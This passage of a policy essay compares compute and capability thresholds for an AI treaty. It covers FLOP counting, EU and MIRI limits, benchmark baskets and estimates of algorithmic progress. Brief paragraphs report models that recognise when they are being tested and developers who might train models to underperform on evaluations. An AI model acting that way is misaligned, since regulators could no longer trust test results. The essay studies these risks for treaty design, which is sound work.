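When Hafstad proposed the 20 percent line for uranium, he could start from a physical minimum, but no theory gives such a minimum for FLOP. The agreement sets its monitored threshold at 10²² FLOP because models trained at that scale "have so far appeared to be innocuous" and, for convenience, because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by mistake.

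MIRI acknowledges that setting the limit too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and that low limits are harder to police. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips.

### How to count FLOP

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text its developer trained it on can estimate the training compute. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. The total is six, so

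training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The Commission's guidelines recommend this formula for some large language models in which every parameter processes every token. It needs an adjustment for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the idle ones do no arithmetic. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

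6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If all 671 billion parameters were counted, the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 18 times the correct figure and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The alternative method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. One of the European Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips. Assuming a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, its training compute was

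200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

This puts the model just above the threshold for general-purpose models. If utilisation was really 40 percent, the result would be 8.6 × 10²², just below the threshold.

The hardware method suits an inspector who does not trust the developer, because the inspector can count the chips and monitor how long they run. The formula based on parameters and tokens relies on figures from the developer's own records.

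Both methods also require deciding which operations to include. For the systemic risk threshold, the Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice texts and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, provided the texts are not public. Safety tests and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something don't count. Nor does the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a new one. For the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, only those that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters count.

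The texts also differ on how to count operations in different number formats. Computers can store a number in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and arithmetic on longer numbers is more precise but slower. The Commission counts every operation equally. The MIRI agreement counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, the agreement would count a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format as 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over its limit of 10²⁴ and so illegal. The Commission's method would count the same run as 6 × 10²³.

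The AI Act and SB 53 add up the compute from all stages of a model's training. The MIRI agreement instead applies its limits to each "training run", and its articles on definitions and training do not specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it is not, a developer could put an old model through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each run would be below the limit of 10²³ FLOP, but their total would be nine times the limit.

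The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold for systemic risk. Laboratories measure uranium enrichment to much tighter tolerances, and they can do it from a sample. Nobody can measure FLOP that way, because the finished weights do not record how many operations produced them. An inspector has to reconstruct the total from the history of the training run.

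### One model against every threshold

An error of 30 percent matters only near a threshold, because the thresholds are at least ten times apart. DeepSeek-V3's true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without changing its position in this table:

| Threshold | FLOP | DeepSeek-V3's compute relative to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute cap treaty, regulation | 10²¹ | 3,300 times |
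| MIRI agreement, monitoring | 10²² | 330 times |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 33 times |
| MIRI agreement, ban on training | 10²⁴ | 3.3 times |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | one third |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | one thirtieth |

A company that wanted to train an identical model under the MIRI agreement would be breaking international law. In the EU it would have to document the model but would not be presumed to create systemic risk, and the main duties in SB 53 would not apply to it at all. (DeepSeek-V3 itself predates the MIRI agreement, so people could go on using it.)

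A regulator who sets a transparency threshold too high misses some reports but can lower the threshold later. MIRI believes that setting the threshold for a prohibition too high could be fatal, so it accepts a limit that bans many harmless models. The figures 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ are therefore not estimates of the same level of danger, and a treaty could not simply copy its threshold from an existing law.

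### Why there is no limit on quantity

Nuclear and chemical rules cover how much material a state has as well as what kind, through measures such as the significant quantity and the 1-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals. The thresholds for AI models specify how much compute went into a model, but none limits how many copies anyone may hold.

A limit on copies would be useless because copying a model takes almost no work. A state that has made 25 kg of highly enriched uranium must repeat the work to make another 25 kg, but a developer that has used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model can copy it without training it again. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about an hour and a half.

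Copying a model's weights also defeats the accounting that nuclear inspectors depend on, because the original file stays intact. An inspector could check that file every day and find nothing missing. A treaty also cannot exempt small amounts, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some laboratories, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand.

Chips are the part of AI that a treaty can count, and their number limits how many copies of a model can run at once, because each copy needs memory and processing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires states to place any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one copy of DeepSeek-V3's weights but not two.

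MIRI chose the number 16 mainly with training in mind. At 50 percent utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of that size could carry out small training runs, but a prohibited run would take impractically long. A lower limit would be stricter but harder to enforce. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

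The cluster limit determines what states must declare, but a state may own any number of chips in monitored facilities. This makes it more like the Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration thresholds than the convention's 1-tonne cap on what a state may hold. The limit would do little about a dangerous model that had already escaped control, since anyone with enough chips could run a copy. A treaty has to prevent the first copy of a model that is dangerous to run at all, whereas nuclear inspectors who miss the diversion of one significant quantity still have reason to guard the rest of the stock.

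## Can a treaty define a model by what it can do?

If a model is too dangerous to run at all, the danger comes from its abilities, such as planning a large cyberattack or carrying out AI research without human help. A capability threshold sets the legal limit at those abilities. It applies to a small model that a clever developer trained cheaply as well as to an enormous one, and drafters would not have to change it whenever training methods improved. For these reasons, MIRI would rather limit capability, although its draft treaty limits training compute.

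Capability does best on the first of the five tests for a definition, because it is about as close to the danger as a rule can get. But it is hard to measure, because an inspector cannot tell what a model can do by examining its weights. Somebody has to run the model on a set of tasks and decide what the results mean.

### From an ability to a pass mark

AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. In early 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before applying this rule, an inspector would have to settle questions such as how much help counts as significant.

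The ability needs a more precise description. "Significantly" implies a comparison, and a model can seem very helpful compared with a textbook but much less so compared with a search engine. The user matters too, since a model that is no use to a novice might save an expert months of work.

Someone also has to choose the tests. Testers can't have people make actual weapons, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks, or trials in which one group plans with the model's help and another without it. A capability threshold therefore relies on a proxy too, though a closer one than training compute.

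The pass mark is a separate decision. Suppose a treaty bans models that can break into a power company's network unaided, and testers give a model 20 attempts on a simulated network. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred on average, the chance that it fails all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The testers would probably see no successes. An attacker who could let the model try 500 times would have a 99 percent chance of getting in at least once, assuming each attempt is independent and the defenders don't react. A pass mark has to account for how often people could repeat the task in real life.

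Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. They can try one instruction or a hundred, provide tools, let the model run for a minute or a week, and train it further for the task. Extra effort can raise the score, but it costs money, so two honest laboratories with different budgets can get different results from the same model.

Finally, the treaty has to specify who runs the tests. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a low score. An outside tester needs access to the model, and may need test material that governments would rather not share.

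### The method proposed for the EU

The European Union has to make these choices because the upper tier of its AI Act covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and high training compute only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) develops a capability test in detail.

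They start with a basket of six existing benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes;
- the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of mathematical problems;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- part of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software;
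- part of MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering.

A benchmark should be widely accepted, publicly available, and inexpensive and quick to run, which roughly means no more than $1,000 and three days of work for one skilled person. It should also measure some general ability that the rest of the basket does not cover. Regulators should drop a benchmark once it is saturated, which the proposal defines as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.

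To show how the scores can be combined, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models. The results form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the columns largely repeat the same information. The team rescaled each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.

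That weighted sum is the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. It accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the table. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it comes to

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

After the rescaling, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23 and 26 percent. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it are closest together.

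The score still needs a threshold, which comes from a reference model. The regulator picks an existing model that it considers to be on the border, and that model's score becomes the line. For illustration, the study uses GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. These are some of its results, with benchmark results in percent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
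| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

Two of these models show why a regulator might want such a test. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, yet the model scores well above GPT-4o. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but that model scores below GPT-4o. If the line were at GPT-4o's level, the compute threshold would misclassify both models.

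Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the data are rough. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 percent on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview, which cannot be right. The overall ranking is still fairly stable. When the researchers left out one benchmark at a time, only about 20 of the 528 pairs of models changed places, judging by the rank correlations they report.

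Even when the ranking of models is stable, some can score too close to a threshold to classify reliably. Mistral Large would have overtaken GPT-4o with four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. A different set of 198 equally difficult questions would typically have changed a score like GPT-4o's by about seven answers through chance alone. By contrast, laboratories can reliably distinguish uranium enriched to 19.75 percent from uranium enriched to 20 percent.

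The proposal would test models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next stage uses GPQA-diamond and MATH, with illustrative cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent, and only models that pass this stage are tested on the more expensive benchmarks. In the study, these cut-offs would not have excluded any of the eight models that beat GPT-4o.

### A reference model in a treaty

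A treaty could define its limit by reference to an existing model, much as SALT II defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light missile already deployed. The drafters would only have to agree that GPT-4o is acceptable and that they do not want anything more capable. They would not have to explain what a score of 0.99 means in practice.

The EU AI Act covers "the most advanced" models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. By July 2025 they already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. A treaty ban would instead have to keep the reference model fixed and replace only the tests.

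A treaty could set its threshold at the capability of a reference model, such as GPT-4o, if the parties kept a copy of that model. They could run it on each new benchmark and use its score as the new threshold. But the test would show only whether another model is more capable than the reference model. If GPT-4o is harmless, a somewhat more capable model may be harmless too, and the test cannot show how much more capable a model must be before it is dangerous.

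### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The principal component method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and Hobbhahn and colleagues had to fill a few gaps with estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this requirement in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistics, which resemble those used to compare school exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected result is

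result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above that level scores 88 percent, and one 10 points below scores 12 percent. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results.

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but both can be placed on the same scale because other models and benchmarks link them. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, without starting a new scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equals about four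 months of progress.

A treaty could set its limit as a score on this scale but, as with a reference model, nobody knows which limit would correspond to a dangerous ability. The scale's zero and the size of a point are conventions. Because the calculation fits all the results together, new data can also change the scores of old models. A model that was under the limit in March could be over it in June, unless the treaty specified one version of the calculation.

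### Benchmarks that wear out

Researchers designed *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, because models were doing too well on existing tests. When Phan and colleagues described it in January 2025, the best model answered 8 percent of the full set correctly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2 percent with tools. The test's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on that version.

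SWE-bench Verified failed in other ways. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The Joint Research Centre had published a basket that included it four months earlier. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Hobbhahn and colleagues had also warned that HumanEval was plausibly saturated and that MMLU-Pro might soon be, so half of their basket was already in doubt.

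Saturation matters less for checking a fixed limit than for ranking models. A benchmark on which the best models score 98 percent can still show that they are above a limit set at 44 percent, even though it cannot rank them. Saturation becomes a problem when the dangerous level of ability is higher than any available test can measure. To write a test for superintelligence, examiners would need tasks that no person and no present model can do, and a reliable way to mark the answers.

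Leaked test questions inflate a model's score, so a treaty that relies on the score could ban a harmless model. Faulty grading lowers the score, so the treaty could miss a dangerous one. Keeping the questions secret can prevent leaks, but the other states then have to trust the state that holds them.

### A model test and a uranium assay

A laboratory that analyses a few milligrams of uranium may get a result slightly above or below the true enrichment. Tests of an AI model tend to underestimate its ability, because testers can easily miss something it can do. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, unless leaked questions or lucky guesses have inflated it.

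DeepSeek-R1, in the last row of the table of scores, is an extreme case. DeepSeek made it by further training the base version of V3 to work through long chains of reasoning. V3 came fifth of the 33 models in the study, but R1 came 31st. R1 got 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond, where each question has four possible answers and blind guessing would give about 25 percent. It scored this low because it kept reaching the limit on output length before submitting an answer, a fault that Hobbhahn and colleagues point out. Under their staged procedure, R1's result on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it from all further tests.

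A test that brings out only half of a model's ability can go unnoticed because its score looks ordinary, whereas anyone would notice a score worse than guessing. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate set-ups, for example with 32 worked examples in the prompt and eight attempts to choose from. Their own procedure uses no examples and a single run, and for software tasks it gives the model a few basic tools, such as a command line and a file editor.

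The test conditions are simple because the results are only needed to compare models with each other, and because every developer can reproduce them. This makes sense for deciding which companies have extra paperwork. But a treaty has to account for the most that anyone could get out of the model, including a criminal who has stolen a copy and will not follow the standard procedure.

The results can also go out of date. Uranium in a sealed cylinder has the same enrichment a year after the inspectors leave, but a model with unchanged weights can become more capable in that year because somebody has written better software around it or can afford to run it for longer. Inspectors would have to test the model again even if nobody had trained it further.

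Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so developers have found it hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out. OpenAI also took precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

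The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity also depends on whether the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". That works for uranium because inspectors can be confident that a few grams are not enough for a bomb. No test gives similar confidence that a highly capable model lacks dangerous abilities. A treaty that banned every model for which testers could not exclude such abilities might ban all the leading ones, while a treaty that banned only models proven to have them might act too late. Which burden of proof a treaty adopts could matter more than which benchmarks it uses.

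Testing a model poses a further difficulty that laboratory tests do not, because some models show signs of recognising that they are in a test. Developers have recorded such signs in system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model's tests and behaviour, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) says that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more of these signs than for the earlier model. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The signs therefore make a low score harder to trust, although they do not show that any model has hidden an ability.

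Even a perfect test can show what a model can do only after the model exists. Inspectors at an enrichment plant, by contrast, can see uranium pass 5 percent and then 20 percent enrichment on its way to weapon grade, and they know what each level means.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models in great detail, but a developer whose model faces a ban has a strong reason to want a low score. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or put little effort into the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch those who did. If the regulator got a much higher score using the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count.

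They also expect reputation to deter cheating, because customers take a low score as a sign of a poor product. This is plausible for a company that sells access to its model in Europe. Reputation would do little to deter a government programme, which has no customers, or a company that could not sell the model at all if it scored higher.

The EU is gradually building up its own testing, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has been able to run its own evaluations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to the models is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without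 prescribing them.

Outside testers are the usual answer to a conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a workshop at which the AI Office presented a system for scoring such testers. They would need skill in testing models and expertise in the field relevant to the danger, such as biology or cybersecurity. They would also have to be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

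The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can place a model in the upper tier because of its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to Commission guidance. *Article 52* of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

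This route appears to be unused so far. Two European Commission publications name no model designated in this way. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) was issued just before enforcement began in August, and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes a panel still working out the scope of its first work on evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, but those models could all have entered the upper tier through their training compute.

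A treaty between rivals would need testers whom both sides accept, and testers would not qualify just by being independent of the developer. The tests could also be sensitive. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, examiners need questions with known answers, and a government that gave those answers to a rival's inspectors would be teaching them about weapon design. One way to avoid this is for each state to write its own secret tests and run them under joint supervision. The states would have to agree in advance on what happens if the two sets of tests give different results.

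### Margins and tests during training

A test may understate a model's ability, so drafters can set the limit well below the level they fear. They can also have inspectors test saved copies of an unfinished model during training. Anthropic combined both ideas in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The company committed to testing a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected the danger.

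If a model becomes able to trigger the warning just after one round of tests, its effective compute will have grown almost fourfold by the next round, which is still short of the sixfold increase at which the danger was expected. The policy also called for new tests every three months, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning.

Testing during training partly solves the timing problem, since inspectors could stop a run before it produced a dangerous model. But this only works if ability grows fairly smoothly and someone has correctly estimated where the danger begins. An unfinished model can also look weaker than it is, because the developer has not yet done the post-training that makes its abilities easy to use. Inspectors might have to do some of this post-training themselves on each saved copy, which would be slow and expensive.

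### Tests of specific dangers

Even with better elicitation, a model with outstanding knowledge of biology and mediocre programming skills gets a middling combined score, because the score adds the results together. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability and high risk are different things, and that a model behind the frontier could still help someone carry out a cyberattack or a nuclear attack.

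Vanschoren therefore wants a second trigger based on tests of specific dangers. The EU's code of practice for developers names four that they must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation are at an early stage. Many safety tests are narrow, and some include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests should also be supplemented with red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of a model.

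The results of such tests are easy to understand, which is an advantage for a treaty. A model that breaks into 12 of 20 realistic networks can plainly attack networks, whereas a combined score of 0.99 needs interpretation. However, the testers would have to examine a version without safeguards. Many safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and someone with the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

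Cost is an obstacle, because a serious test of each danger needs specialists and can take weeks. Vanschoren would reserve the most expensive tests for models that pass a general capability threshold or whose developers intend them for high-risk fields. This saves money but partly defeats the purpose of testing for specific dangers, because a model with modest general scores and one dangerous skill would get the full tests only if its developer had declared a high-risk use. A treaty could catch some of these models by requiring one cheap screening test for each danger on every model above a low compute threshold.

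## Why does the compute needed for a given capability keep falling?

A treaty could set one compute threshold above which inspectors test models and a higher one above which training is banned. As developers learn to get more out of the same amount of compute, each threshold comes to correspond to a more capable model. Algorithmic progress means that better methods or data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability over time. For example, if reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP now, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of four.

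Researchers also use the term effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen starting date. If a developer's methods have become four times as efficient since that date, it can use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the starting date. A model's abilities depend on effective compute, so a fixed treaty limit on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve.

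### How far a fixed limit drifts

Let *g* be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years,

compute needed = original compute ÷ *g*^*t*.

A limit that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore allows, after *t* years, models that would have taken 10²⁴ × *g*^*t* FLOP at the start. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The table shows what those two rates would do, along with a rate of 10:

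| Fall per year | Time for the requirement to halve | What a 10²⁴ limit allows after two years, in FLOP at the start | Time on 16 H100 chips after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁴ | 243 days |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10²⁶ | 73 days |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 12 days |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, then after two years MIRI's ban on training would allow models that would originally have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, so much of this fall could happen before the first inspection.

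The last column starts at 730 days, the time 16 H100s would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the largest cluster MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, after two years the same capability would take 10²² FLOP, or about a week on the same chips. Below 10²² FLOP, the agreement lets anyone train without permission. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it would reach that level in a little over four years.

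According to Barnett, if the compute needed fell so far that a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI through compute at all.

The formula does not show when a limit becomes unsafe, because that depends on how far below the dangerous level of compute the limit was set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as leaving some room for algorithmic progress. If building a superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins, the limit would start with a thousandfold margin. That margin would last 6.3 years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, three years if it fell tenfold and about 20 months if it fell sixtyfold. Nobody can calculate how long the real margin will last, because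 its size is unknown.

### Estimates from existing models

To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep training compute secret, and models reach the top scores on most benchmarks too quickly for researchers to use them to compare models over many years.

The simplest way to measure the fall is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that in image recognition the measured rate could vary about tenfold with the choice of test and pass mark. An easy pass mark makes better methods look unimportant because an old model could have reached it with somewhat more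 compute, whereas the same model might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) applies this method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher drew a separate line for each of several capability levels. The median was a 16-fold fall in the compute needed per year, and an average that he weighted by judgement was about 60-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, and he put an 80 percent chance on the true figure being between 2 and 200.

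These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. That is the right measure for a treaty meant to keep a known capability out of reach, but it is less clearly right for superintelligence, which nobody has built.

A trend line fitted to only a few points can also give an absurd rate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives two examples in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026. One of Scher's capability levels implied a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. The other example compares Grok 4 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month later, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a fall of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

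A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fit a statistical formula to 231 models at once. The formula related each model's error in predicting text to its size, the amount of training data and the year. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The study covered only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

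Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a weakness in the statistics. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, methods differ, and companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well theirs work. If companies with worse methods compensate by using more data, the formula underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much to progress over time. If companies with better methods use more data, it underestimates progress.

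Whitfill uses one exponent, which describes how quickly a model's error falls as its training data grows, to show how far off the 2024 study could be. The study estimated this exponent at about 0.04, but experiments that hold methods fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the study divides by the exponent to calculate the rate of progress, that rate could be about nine times too high. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every 8 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the study.

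Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach, using the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* reflects how much capability extra compute buys and *b* reflects the quality of the methods and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

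e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point in the estimate is *k*, which is based on only twelve models. The compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year if *k* is estimated from the Llama 2 family alone, and by a factor of 20 if it is estimated from the Llama 3.1 family. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 (no fall) to 50.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how much a compute cap could slow progress without any limit on methods. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed. A cap would then slow progress to a little over half its former pace. This assumes that methods would keep improving as fast as before, which is disputed.

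Ho's February 2026 essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. This is higher than the earlier figure of 3 partly because it includes post-training, which earlier estimates mostly left out. To support a rate of "several times per year", Ho compares two OpenAI models. The later model, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, which implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

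Estimates of progress can be similar without measuring the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of about 3 a year, but for the fall in the cost of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes that figure alongside the 8-month halving time and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Treaty drafters cannot tell from a fall in the cost of answering questions how much compute somebody needs to train a model.

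### Estimates from experiments

Experimenters can avoid the problem Whitfill describes, because they choose both the methods and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. They also compared how older and newer designs improved with scale, then extrapolated to the size of typical notable models in 2023.

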